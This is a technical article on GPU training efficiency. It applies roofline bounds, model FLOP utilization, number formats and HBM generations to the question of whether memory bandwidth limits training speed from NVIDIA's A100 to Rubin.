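# Memory bandwidth per FLOP and realized training utilization, from the A100 to Rubin

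## Peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth and model FLOP utilization

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which developers do on hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs). Chip makers rate a GPU by its peak FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) it could complete each second if its matrix units were never idle. Those units work on numbers stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM beside the processor, whose bandwidth is measured in bytes per second. Between NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 and its Rubin chips of 2026, peak FLOP/s grew faster than HBM bandwidth, at least when each chip is rated in its fastest number format. If a new chip has several times the FLOP/s of its predecessor but less memory bandwidth per FLOP, how much faster does it train a model?

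The memory wall is the pessimistic claim that memory improves too slowly for chips to make use of added arithmetic speed. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) estimated that over 20 years, the peak FLOP/s of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. These rates compound to increases of about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold, respectively. However, their own measurements come from running finished models, BERT and GPT-2, on an Intel CPU with one input at a time, and they saw the bottleneck mainly in serving models to users. Training processes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together, which substantially changes the balance between arithmetic and memory.

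### The chip and the training step

A GPU does its arithmetic in many small processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, has 132. Each contains matrix units (Tensor Cores) that multiply small blocks of numbers, slower general-purpose units for everything else, and up to 228 KB of working memory. All 132 share a 50 MB cache. The H100 also has 80 GB of off-chip HBM, which delivers 3.35 TB per second. On-chip memory is far faster than HBM but far smaller, so a kernel (one function running across the GPU's many threads) is fast when its working data stay on the chip, according to *TileMaxSim* (2026), a paper on kernels for search.

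Peak FLOP/s is calculated rather than measured, and the calculation does not include memory. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* multiplies the A100's 108 multiprocessors by its 1.41 GHz clock rate and by the 2,048 FLOP each multiprocessor completes per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 TFLOP/s.

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies the tokens' activations (the intermediate results that represent them) by matrices of weights, and the last layer predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. Finally, the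 optimizer updates the weights using the gradients and running averages stored in HBM.

General matrix multiplications (GEMMs) and attention, the operation that lets tokens use information from one another, account for nearly all the FLOP. According to *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-written training software, normalization, activation functions and the optimizer account for a negligible share of the FLOP but still take measurable time because memory access limits their speed.

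### The roofline bound

Suppose an operation needs F FLOP and moves B bytes to or from HBM. The arithmetic takes at least F divided by the peak, and the traffic takes at least B divided by the bandwidth. If the two overlap perfectly, the operation lasts as long as the longer of them. Dividing F by that time gives

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, HBM bandwidth × F/B).

The ratio F/B is the operation's arithmetic intensity, in FLOP per byte. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) introduced this bound for the multicore processors of the time. On a graph of speed against intensity, the bound looks like a roof that slopes upward and then turns flat at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Operations with lower intensity are memory-bound, and those with higher intensity are compute-bound.

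Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 (two bytes per number) takes 2 × 4,096³ = 137 billion FLOP, because each of the 4,096² entries in the product needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. Reading two matrices and writing one moves 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or 101 MB. The GEMM's intensity is therefore 1,365 FLOP per byte, far above the H100's ridge point of 295, which is its peak of 989 TFLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. At these peak rates, the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and moving the data takes 30, so the GEMM is compute-bound and HBM is idle for more than three quarters of the time.

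Adding the same two matrices entry by entry moves the same 101 MB but requires only 17 million FLOP, an intensity of one sixth of a FLOP per byte. The addition takes 30 microseconds however fast the arithmetic units are, so the chip runs at 0.56 TFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of its peak.

The table shows how much a higher peak FLOP/s speeds up a program that alternates the two operations. It gives the shortest possible run times on hypothetical chips with the H100's memory bandwidth and a multiple of its peak FLOP/s.

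| Peak, relative to H100 | GEMM | Addition | Total | Speed-up | Share of peak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 139 µs | 30 µs | 169 µs | 1.0× | 82% |
| 2× | 69 µs | 30 µs | 100 µs | 1.7× | 70% |
| 4× | 35 µs | 30 µs | 65 µs | 2.6× | 54% |
| 8× | 30 µs | 30 µs | 60 µs | 2.8× | 29% |

Up to four times the peak, the GEMM speeds up in proportion and the addition does not speed up at all. At eight times, the GEMM is memory-bound too. With each row of the table, the program runs faster but uses a smaller share of peak, so a falling share does not mean that the new chip is no better. One addition per GEMM is an arbitrary mix, but the same effect occurs in real models. In a 2020 talk on Tensor Cores, NVIDIA described a network whose compute-bound layers ran six times faster but which ran less than twice as fast as a whole. Programmers can reduce this effect by fusing operations, for instance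 by doing the addition while the GEMM's result is still on the chip, which saves a round trip to HBM.

Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD chips, the two-core Opteron X2 and the four-core X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s of the X2 but the same memory bandwidth, because it used the same socket. The ridge point therefore rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A kernel with an intensity below 1 FLOP per byte ran no faster on the X4, and one with an intensity of 2 ran less than twice as fast.

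Whether a GEMM is compute-bound depends on its shape. For an M × K matrix times a K × N matrix in a 16-bit format, NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the intensity as MNK/(MK + NK + MN). With all three sides at 8,192, the intensity is 2,730 FLOP per byte. Cutting N to 128 lowers it to 124, below the ridge point of even the older V100 (139). In a model's layers, N is the number of tokens that pass through a weight matrix together. A chatbot writing one token at a time for one user has N = 1 and an intensity below 1, so measurements on serving are a poor guide to training. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models lie in between because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, so each expert gets only part of the batch.

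An operation of a given shape can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of GPU kernels, takes this into account. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a layer with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 512 tokens has an arithmetic intensity of 315, which is well above the V100's ridge point but only slightly above the H100's.

The derivation gives an upper bound, and real kernels often fall below it. It assumes that each input is read from HBM only once, but the three matrices in the worked example do not fit in the H100's cache together, so a kernel may have to fetch parts of them again. It also assumes enough parallel work to fill the chip.

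### Model FLOP utilization

The usual measure for a whole training run is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. MFU is a chip's realized throughput (the model FLOP it completes per second in an actual run) divided by its peak FLOP/s. For the same model on two chips, the speed-up per chip is the ratio of the peaks times the ratio of the MFUs. If the peak rises 2.5-fold and MFU falls from 40% to 32%, training runs twice as fast.

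Model FLOP are estimated from the number of parameters and training tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP, and the backward pass takes twice as many. Training a model with N parameters therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. In an MoE model, N includes only the parameters active for a given token.

The 6ND rule omits the attention operations that involve no model weights. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates the PaLM formula, which adds 12LHQT FLOP per token for these operations in a model with L layers and H attention heads of width Q, trained on sequences of T tokens. In each layer, comparing a token's query with T keys takes 2HQT FLOP, and combining the T values takes another 2HQT. Including the backward pass triples this total. The formula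 counts attention over the full sequence for every token, although a token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports a training run of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 32 GPUs of NVIDIA's GB200 system (Blackwell generation), using the TorchTitan training code. Without the input embedding, which is a table look-up, the model has 7.50 billion parameters, so 6N is 45.0 billion FLOP per token. With 32 layers, 32 heads of width 128 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the attention term adds 12.9 billion, or 22% of the total of 57.9 billion. Each GPU processed 18,812 tokens per second in BF16, which is 1,089 TFLOP/s, or an MFU of 43.6% against a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

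Developers count different operations in the numerator of MFU, sometimes changing the result enough to matter. *Innata-0* (2026) reports an MFU of 25.3% for the main network of a video model and 31.0% for the same run when a frozen encoder that processes the video in every update is included, both against the H100's BF16 peak. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, uses active parameters when that count is available and total parameters otherwise. For an MoE model with a tenth of its parameters active, using the total would inflate the parameter term tenfold.

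### Recomputation and hardware FLOP utilization

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues at NVIDIA (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate that these take up sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes per layer, where b is the number of sequences, s the number of tokens in each, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads. In the 530-billion-parameter model they timed, one sequence of 2,048 tokens produces 4.1 GB of activations per layer and 432 GB across all 105 layers, compared with the 80 GB of memory on an A100.

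Spreading the activations over several GPUs helps. The other standard remedy is activation recomputation, in which the software discards most activations and computes them again during the backward pass. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, so the chip executes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 required without recomputation. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts this repeated work but MFU does not, so with full recomputation HFU is about four thirds of MFU.

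On 280 A100s, a training step of the 530-billion-parameter model took 49.05 seconds with full recomputation. The step fell to 37.83 seconds, with an MFU of 56.0% and an HFU of 57.0%, when the team split the activations more finely among GPUs and recomputed only the parts of attention that take a lot of memory to store but little compute to redo. Scaling by the step times gives the slower version an MFU of about 43% and an HFU of about 58%. The matrix units were about equally busy in both versions, but a quarter of their work in the slower one was repetition. A shortage of memory capacity, not bandwidth, forced this repetition, and HFU alone would not have shown the time lost to it.

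### Number formats and the choice of peak

Matrix units work faster on shorter numbers, so a chip has a different peak FLOP/s for each format. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, with eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. FP8 uses 8 bits, commonly with four for the exponent and three for the fraction. NVFP4 uses 4 bits per value, enough for eight magnitudes from 0 to 6. It extends this range with an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 values, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per value, and a 32-bit scale factor for the whole tensor. MXFP4, a related format, has one 8-bit scale factor for every 32 values, and that factor must be a power of two.

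NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, both with an asterisk. According to an H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the asterisk means that the ratings assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity here means that half the entries of one matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern that the hardware can skip. Ordinary training multiplies dense matrices, for which the H100's peaks are 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8, the latter being the same number as the sparse BF16 rating.

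A run that achieves 400 TFLOP/s per H100 has an MFU of 40% against the dense BF16 peak, 20% against the dense FP8 peak and 10% against the sparse FP8 peak. The ridge point also depends on which peak is used. *TileMaxSim* warns that using the sparse 16-bit rating by mistake raises it from 295 to 591 FLOP per byte, enough to change whether a kernel is classified as memory-bound.

Hu's FP4 runs show how much utilization depends on which peak is used as the denominator. The fastest run, in MXFP4, reached 37,877 tokens per second per GPU. Hu divides by the BF16 peak, which gives 87.7%, and notes that utilization calculated this way could exceed 100%. Against the GB200's dense FP4 peak, which is four times as high, it would be 22%. Neither peak quite fits, because the run kept its output layer and some other operations in BF16. The token rates are easier to interpret. The MXFP4 run trained 2.0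 times as fast as the BF16 run, partly because it used larger local batches and less recomputation, but its final training loss was 6.5% higher.

A shorter number format raises the ridge point but also reduces memory traffic. If the 4,096-wide GEMM takes FP8 inputs and writes a BF16 result, it moves 67 MB instead of 101 MB, and its intensity rises to 2,048 FLOPs per byte, still well above the H100's FP8 ridge point of 591. However, operations that stay in BF16 get no faster, and conversion adds work. Software has to compute scale factors and pack the values before the matrix units can start. Hu notes that if separate kernels do this through HBM, the time they take can cancel the gain from the faster GEMM.

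### Other causes of low utilization

A memory wall would lower MFU from one chip to the next, but so would several unrelated problems. Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, lists 22 separate constraints on machine-learning systems, including communication, failures and checkpointing. The paper's model multiplies peak speed by a single efficiency factor to get measured speed. That factor includes everything from kernel launch time to delays caused by slow machines, and MFU combines causes in the same way.

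Some of the losses occur on the chip and don't involve HBM. GPU libraries divide a GEMM's output into tiles and assign them to the multiprocessors. In an NVIDIA example, a matrix with 1,536 columns produces exactly 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor of an A100. Adding eight columns produces 117 tiles, so nine multiprocessors start a second round while 99 sit idle, and throughput roughly halves. Lower clock speeds also reduce utilization. An A100 that slows from 1.41 to 1.2 GHz to stay within its power limit can do at most 265 TFLOP/s, so even a perfect GEMM would show 85% utilization.

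Communication between chips can also limit utilization. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) describes a hypothetical chip with 10 TFLOP/s, 2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth and 0.5 TB/s of bandwidth to neighbouring chips. An operation with an intensity of 10 is above the chip's ridge point of 5. But if it does 2 TFLOP of work and has to exchange 1 TB with other chips, the arithmetic takes 0.2 seconds and the exchange takes 2 seconds, which caps the operation at a tenth of peak. In practice the loss can be much smaller. When Korthikanti and colleagues scaled training from 280 to 2,240 A100s, the added exchange of gradients lowered MFU from 56.0% to 54.2%.

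Large models also lose time to pipelining, which splits a model's layers in order across groups of GPUs. The later groups wait at the start of each step for work to arrive. The 530-billion-parameter model had 35 groups and 280 sequences per step. Under the simplest schedule, each group would have been idle for 34 of the 314 time slots in a step, or 11%. The team's interleaved schedule cuts this to about 4%.

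Failures lower average MFU over a long run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, against a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, and 18% once the slow steps after restarts are included. The three-point difference is unrelated to memory bandwidth. Bandwidth might affect the 21% figure, but finding out would require the time each operation takes or readings from on-chip counters, such as those behind Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), NVIDIA's own estimate of how busy the matrix units are.

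## Specifications from the A100 to Rubin

The table gives peak FLOP/s, HBM capacity and bandwidth, and the resulting ridge points for six NVIDIA GPUs. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. GB200 is a board that joins an Arm CPU to two Blackwell GPUs, and GB300 uses two Blackwell Ultra GPUs instead. NVIDIA installs 72 of these GPUs in a rack. Rubin, the 2026 generation, comes in a similar rack. All figures are per GPU, and peak FLOP/s are dense.

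| GPU | BF16, TFLOP/s | FP8, TFLOP/s | NVFP4, TFLOP/s | HBM, GB | HBM, TB/s | Ridge point, BF16 | Ridge point, FP8 | Ridge point, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | – | – | 80 | 2.04 | 153 | – | – |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | – |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 | – |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 8 | 313 | 625 | 1,250 |
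| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8 | 313 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

NVIDIA does not publish these ratings on a common basis. For the GB200, NVIDIA lists 20 PFLOP/s in FP8 (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s), but that covers two GPUs and assumes sparsity, so the dense peak of one GPU is 5 PFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same dense figure. For the GB300, NVIDIA lists 1,080 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 for the whole rack, or 15 PFLOP/s per GPU. NVIDIA's training figures for Rubin are already dense.

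The dense BF16 peak rose by 60% from Blackwell to Rubin, but the rack pages don't show this because their figures, 360 PFLOP/s for Blackwell and 288 for Rubin, are not both dense. The 50 PFLOP/s that NVIDIA advertises for Rubin in NVFP4 is a sparse rating for inference (running a finished model). Eight-GPU Blackwell servers have slightly lower per-GPU ratings than the racks, so Beam's MFU on the B300 is based on a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s.

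### Bandwidth per FLOP in each format

From the H100 to Rubin, peak BF16 FLOP/s rose 4.0-fold and HBM bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, so the ridge point fell from 295 to 208 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth is therefore no reason to expect a lower MFU on Rubin than on the H100 for a run that stays in BF16.

In FP8, the peak rose 8.8-fold and the ridge point rose from 591 to 911. If each chip uses its fastest format, FP8 on the H100 and NVFP4 on Rubin, the peak rose 17.7-fold and the ridge point tripled. Bandwidth per FLOP therefore rose by 42% or fell by 68% between the same two chips, depending on which formats are compared. Memory capacity rose only 3.6-fold.

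The ridge point rose and fell between the two chips. The H200 had the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, so its BF16 ridge point was 206, almost the same as Rubin's. The GB200 raised the BF16 ridge point back up to 313. The GB300 raised the ridge point only in NVFP4, and Rubin's NVFP4 ridge point is 3% lower than the GB300's.

The formats diverge because NVIDIA has put most of the new arithmetic capacity into the narrow formats. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) says that NVIDIA raised Blackwell Ultra's FP4 speed without a newer manufacturing process by giving up higher-precision units to make room. The specification sheets are consistent with this, since dense FP4 speed rose by half from the GB200 rack to the GB300 rack, while the speed of FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific simulation, fell from 2,880 TFLOP/s to 100. For Rubin, *Vera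 Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes matrix units that, in one instruction, multiply and sum strips of FP8 or FP4 numbers twice as long as Blackwell's.

Real training runs mix formats, as Hu's FP4 runs did. When such a run moves from an H100 in FP8 to Rubin in NVFP4, its main GEMMs could speed up by as much as 17.7 times, its memory-bound operations by 5.7 times and its remaining BF16 GEMMs by only 4.0 times. Some of the resulting drop in MFU would look like a memory wall but would come from the BF16 GEMMs speeding up less than the main ones.

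In the program from the roofline example, which alternates a 4,096-wide GEMM with a BF16 addition, the share of peak in use can rise or fall from the H100 to Rubin, depending on the GEMM's format. With everything in BF16, the program's shortest possible time falls from 169 microseconds to 39.6. This 4.3-fold speed-up is slightly more than the rise in peak, so the share of peak in use goes from 82% to 87%. With the GEMM in each chip's fastest format, the time falls about 11-fold, from 99.5 microseconds to 9.2, but the share of peak drops from 70% to 43%. On Rubin, the addition now takes longer than the GEMM (5.2 microseconds against 3.9).

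### How many tokens must share each weight

Ridge points exaggerate the change between formats, because a 4-bit number also takes fewer bytes to move. A fairer measure is the number of tokens that must use a weight each time the chip reads it from HBM. Each token needs 2 FLOP per weight in the forward pass. If T tokens share one read of a weight that occupies b bytes, the chip does 2T FLOP for every b bytes, and the arithmetic takes at least as long as the read when

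T ≥ (peak FLOP/s ÷ HBM bandwidth) × b/2.

b is 2 in BF16, where T equals the ridge point, and 1 in FP8. In NVFP4, b is 0.5625 (4.5 bits), so Rubin needs 1,823 × 0.5625/2 ≈ 513 tokens.

| GPU | Tokens per weight read, BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 153 | – | – |
| H100 | 295 | 295 | – |
| H200 | 206 | 206 | – |
| GB200 | 313 | 313 | 352 |
| GB300 | 313 | 313 | 527 |
| Rubin | 208 | 456 | 513 |

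On the H100, going from BF16 to FP8 doubles peak throughput and halves the bytes per value, so the requirement stays at 295. From the H100 in FP8 to Rubin in NVFP4, the requirement rises 1.7-fold, while the ridge point rises threefold. Rubin can read 10.2 times as many NVFP4 values per second as the H100 can read FP8 values, but its peak throughput is 17.7 times as high.

These token counts are minimums because they assume that the chip reads each weight exactly once, that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, and that both run at their full rated speeds. They also leave out all memory traffic except the weights. This understates Rubin's count in particular, because kernels often write their results in BF16 even when the inputs have 4 bits. With input activations and BF16 results included, a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 377 tokens to become compute-bound on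 the H100 in FP8 and 1,193 on Rubin in NVFP4. If the matrix is 2,048 on each side, the H100 needs 521 tokens, while Rubin stays memory-bound however many tokens there are. Software can avoid some of this extra traffic by using the results before they leave the chip or by writing them in a shorter format.

The backward pass can be even more demanding. One of its two GEMMs produces a gradient for every weight. If the software writes those gradients to HBM as 32-bit numbers, the GEMM needs about 1,180 tokens on the H100 in FP8, and 3,650 on Rubin in NVFP4, for its computation to take as long as the writes alone.

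Training a dense model usually clears these thresholds, since a single sequence of 8,192 tokens has 16 times the 513 tokens that Rubin needs in the forward pass. MoE models have less margin because each expert receives only some of the tokens. If a model sends each token through 8 of 256 experts, an expert receives one token in 32 on average, so a layer needs about 9,500 tokens on the H100 and 16,400 on Rubin for each expert to have enough. Developers can gather tokens from several GPUs to reach these counts, but this requires more communication.

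Patel and colleagues call memory bandwidth the main limit on token throughput in both training and inference. However, their detailed analysis concerns inference, and part of it suggests that training needs less bandwidth than they imply. Before a chatbot writes its answer, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, much as the forward pass of training processes a sequence. Patel and colleagues estimate that this phase leaves most of Rubin's HBM bandwidth idle. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced a chip for this phase, the Rubin CPX, with 20 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 and only 2 TB/s of bandwidth from cheaper graphics memory. The CPX would need about 2,800 tokens per weight read to reach its ridge point of 10,000 FLOP per byte. NVIDIA would have had little reason to design it if Rubin's ridge point of 1,823 FLOP per byte were already too high for work on thousands of tokens at once. Training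 also has a backward pass and an optimizer, so the comparison covers only part of a training step.

Peak FLOP/s overstates what a chip can sustain, so a ridge point calculated from it is too high. Patel and colleagues expect power limits to keep the CPX well below its peak, as with NVIDIA's other GPUs. If a chip sustains 70% of its peak FLOP/s at full memory bandwidth, its effective ridge point is 30% lower than the figure calculated from its spec sheet.

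### HBM3, HBM3e and HBM4

Each HBM stack connects to the processor through a very wide interface, and its bandwidth is the number of data pins times the speed of each pin. The next table breaks down the six GPUs' memory this way, with pin speeds calculated from the rated bandwidth.

| GPU | Memory | Stacks | Data pins | Gbit/s per pin | GB per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | HBM2e | 5 | 5,120 | 3.2 | 16 |
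| H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 5,120 | 5.2 | 16 |
| H200 | HBM3e | 6 | 6,144 | 6.3 | 24 |
| GB200 | HBM3e | 8 | 8,192 | 7.8 | 24 |
| GB300 | HBM3e | 8 | 8,192 | 7.8 | 36 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 16,384 | 9.4 | 36 |

HBM3 and HBM3e both have 1,024 data pins per stack, but HBM3e runs them faster. HBM4 doubles the number of pins to 2,048. This doubling accounts for most of the increase in bandwidth from the GB300 to Rubin, since the pins are only 1.2 times as fast and the number of stacks is the same. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth increases 5.7-fold, the product of 1.6 times as many stacks, twice as many pins per stack and 1.8 times the speed per pin.

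The memory makers' comparisons show the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that a Micron HBM4 stack has 2.3 times the bandwidth of its HBM3e predecessor. According to TweakTown's *Samsung officially ships HBM4 ready for NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI chips*, Samsung's HBM4 pins run 1.22 times as fast as the fastest HBM3e pins, but a stack delivers up to 2.7 times the bandwidth. The 2.7 figure is for the pins' top speed of 13 Gbit/s; their normal speed is 11.7 Gbit/s.

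A memory stack's capacity depends on how many layers of DRAM it has and how much each layer holds, not on the width of its interface. Blackwell Ultra gained its extra memory by going from eight layers to twelve, as heise online's *Nvidia* reported when NVIDIA announced the chip. Micron's HBM4 stack for Rubin has twelve layers and 36 GB, the same as its HBM3e stack, and Rubin still has eight stacks. Capacity therefore stayed at 288 GB while the NVFP4 peak rose 2.3-fold. The usable amount may have grown a little. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts it at 278 GB for the GB300, whereas NVIDIA's rack total for Rubin works out to the full 288 GB per GPU. Rubin's memory will barely reduce the need for activation recomputation in models that require it to fit on a GB300.

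A chip with more bandwidth and the same capacity can read its entire memory in less time. A full read takes 24 milliseconds on the H100, 36 on the GB300 and 15 on Rubin. Faster reads directly speed up the optimizer, which is memory-bound.

### How Rubin's bandwidth changed before launch

Rubin's rated bandwidth changed three times between its announcement and volume production. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that it was 13 TB/s at NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2025, with 288 GB of HBM4 and up to 50 PFLOP/s of FP4. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported an increase to 20.5 TB/s. NVIDIA raised the figure again, to about 22 TB/s, at the CES trade show in January 2026. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet still listed 22 TB/s, with a footnote that all values were preliminary. By the end of October, the product page listed 19.2 TB/s.

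The ridge points below use Rubin's current peaks throughout, to isolate the effect of bandwidth.

| Date | HBM, TB/s | Gbit/s per pin | Ridge point, BF16 | Ridge point, NVFP4 | Tokens per weight read, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.4 | 308 | 2,692 | 757 |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 10 | 195 | 1,707 | 480 |
| January to June 2026 | 22 | 10.75 | 182 | 1,591 | 447 |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.375 | 208 | 1,823 | 513 |

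Peak FLOP/s hardly changed over the same period. The sparse FP4 rating stayed at 50 PFLOP/s. Patel and colleagues gave the dense rating as 33.3 PFLOP/s in September 2025, compared with 35 in the June datasheet, and the October revision left the GPU's peaks unchanged. With the original 13 TB/s, Rubin would have had a slightly higher BF16 ridge point than the H100. The improvement in bandwidth per BF16 FLOP therefore comes from one or more decisions NVIDIA made after announcing the chip.

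TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) attributes the January increase to NVIDIA's wish to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X, but NVIDIA has not confirmed this interpretation.

NVIDIA has only partly explained the later cut. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, writes that NVIDIA "quietly edited" the specification sheet. An NVIDIA representative then told Wccftech that the earlier figures had been preliminary targets and that the final ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). The statement doesn't explain why the hardware missed the target. Micron and Samsung both advertise pin speeds above 11 Gbit/s, more than the 10.75 Gbit/s required for 22 TB/s, so slow memory is not an obvious cause, although advertised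 speeds may not hold across every stack in volume production. The limit could also come from the GPU's side of the interface or from power.

The cut from 22 to 19.2 TB/s makes a purely memory-bound kernel take 15% longer and does not slow a compute-bound one. The GEMM-and-addition program, with its GEMM in NVFP4, takes 9.2 microseconds instead of 8.5, or 8% longer. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's bandwidth at 2.8 times Blackwell Ultra's, but the cut lowers that ratio to 2.4.

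At the same time, NVIDIA lowered each GPU's NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s and raised the bandwidth of the network between racks from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). For models that exchange a lot of data within the rack, the 17% cut in NVLink bandwidth could reduce performance more than the 13% cut in HBM bandwidth.

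The specifications of the eight-GPU server, HGX Rubin NVL8, fell more than the rack's. Its total HBM bandwidth dropped from 176 to 130 TB/s, or 16.25 TB/s per GPU, and TecStudio reports that its NVFP4 peak fell from 280 to 270 PFLOP/s. ServerNews reports that its memory shrank from 2.3 to 2 TB. The new bandwidth and peak give an NVFP4 ridge point of 2,077 FLOP per byte and a requirement of 584 tokens per weight read, both 14% higher than in the rack. A utilization figure for "Rubin" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two systems it came from.

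NVIDIA did not revise its training projection. In both the June datasheet and the current page, it projects that Rubin racks need a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 racks to train a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model on 100 trillion tokens in a month. This fourfold gain per GPU exceeds the 3.5-fold rise in peak NVFP4 throughput, so NVIDIA must be assuming either higher utilization on Rubin or a slower number format on the GB200. It doesn't specify the utilization or the format.

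### Comparison with the long-run trend

Gholami and colleagues' 20-year trend for earlier hardware would have predicted a ninefold rise in peak FLOP/s and a 2.6-fold rise in bandwidth over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. Peak FP8 FLOP/s did rise almost ninefold, but bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, or 2.4-fold every two years, compared with the historical 1.6-fold. Whether peak FLOP/s grew faster than bandwidth again depends on the format, since peak FLOP/s grew 2.0-fold every two years in BF16, 3.0-fold in FP8 and 4.2-fold from FP8 to NVFP4.

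The trend is similar over the six years from the A100 to Rubin. Bandwidth grew 2.1-fold every two years and peak BF16 throughput grew 2.3-fold, so the BF16 ridge point rose only from 153 to 208. Peak throughput grew 4.8-fold every two years when comparing the A100's BF16 with Rubin's NVFP4. Memory capacity grew the slowest, at 1.5-fold every two years.

A few chips from one company over six years are weak evidence for a new trend, and part of the gain in bandwidth came from NVIDIA increasing the number of HBM stacks per GPU from five to eight. Patel and colleagues estimated that HBM had become the most expensive component of the GB300 package. Wccftech's *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory* (2026) describes a successor with 4 TB/s per stack, so eight stacks would provide 32 TB/s. A chip with that bandwidth could reach 58 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 before its ridge point exceeded Rubin's.

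## One training step, operation by operation

Rubin's ridge point in NVFP4 matters only for operations whose arithmetic intensity is near or below it. The main example is one layer of a dense model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, processing 8,192 tokens. In the forward pass, the layer normalizes each token's 8,192 activations, uses a GEMM to turn them into queries, keys and values, and rotates the queries and keys to encode each token's position. After attention, another GEMM projects the output, and the layer adds the result to its input (the residual addition).

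The feed-forward block follows another normalization. Its gate and up projections are GEMMs that each widen a token to 28,672 values. An activation function called SwiGLU merges the two sets into one, and the down projection narrows it to 8,192 values before a final residual addition. The counts below exclude attention, which has its own kernels and limits.

### Dense GEMMs

If eight GPUs split the up projection, each multiplies the 8,192 tokens by a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 3,584 outputs, which takes 481 billion FLOP. In BF16, the GEMM reads 134 MB of activations and 59 MB of weights and writes 59 MB of results. Its intensity is about 1,900 FLOP per byte, 6.5 times the H100's ridge point. The arithmetic takes 486 microseconds, and the memory traffic takes 75 microseconds.

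On Rubin, with NVFP4 inputs and a BF16 output, the same GEMM moves 113 MB and its intensity rises to about 4,300. The arithmetic now takes 13.7 microseconds and the traffic 5.9, so the GEMM is still compute-bound, but its intensity is only 2.3 times the ridge point. In BF16 on Rubin, the ratio would be 9.2. Adding tokens would raise the NVFP4 intensity only slightly, toward a limit of 5,000, because every extra token also adds inputs to read and results to write.

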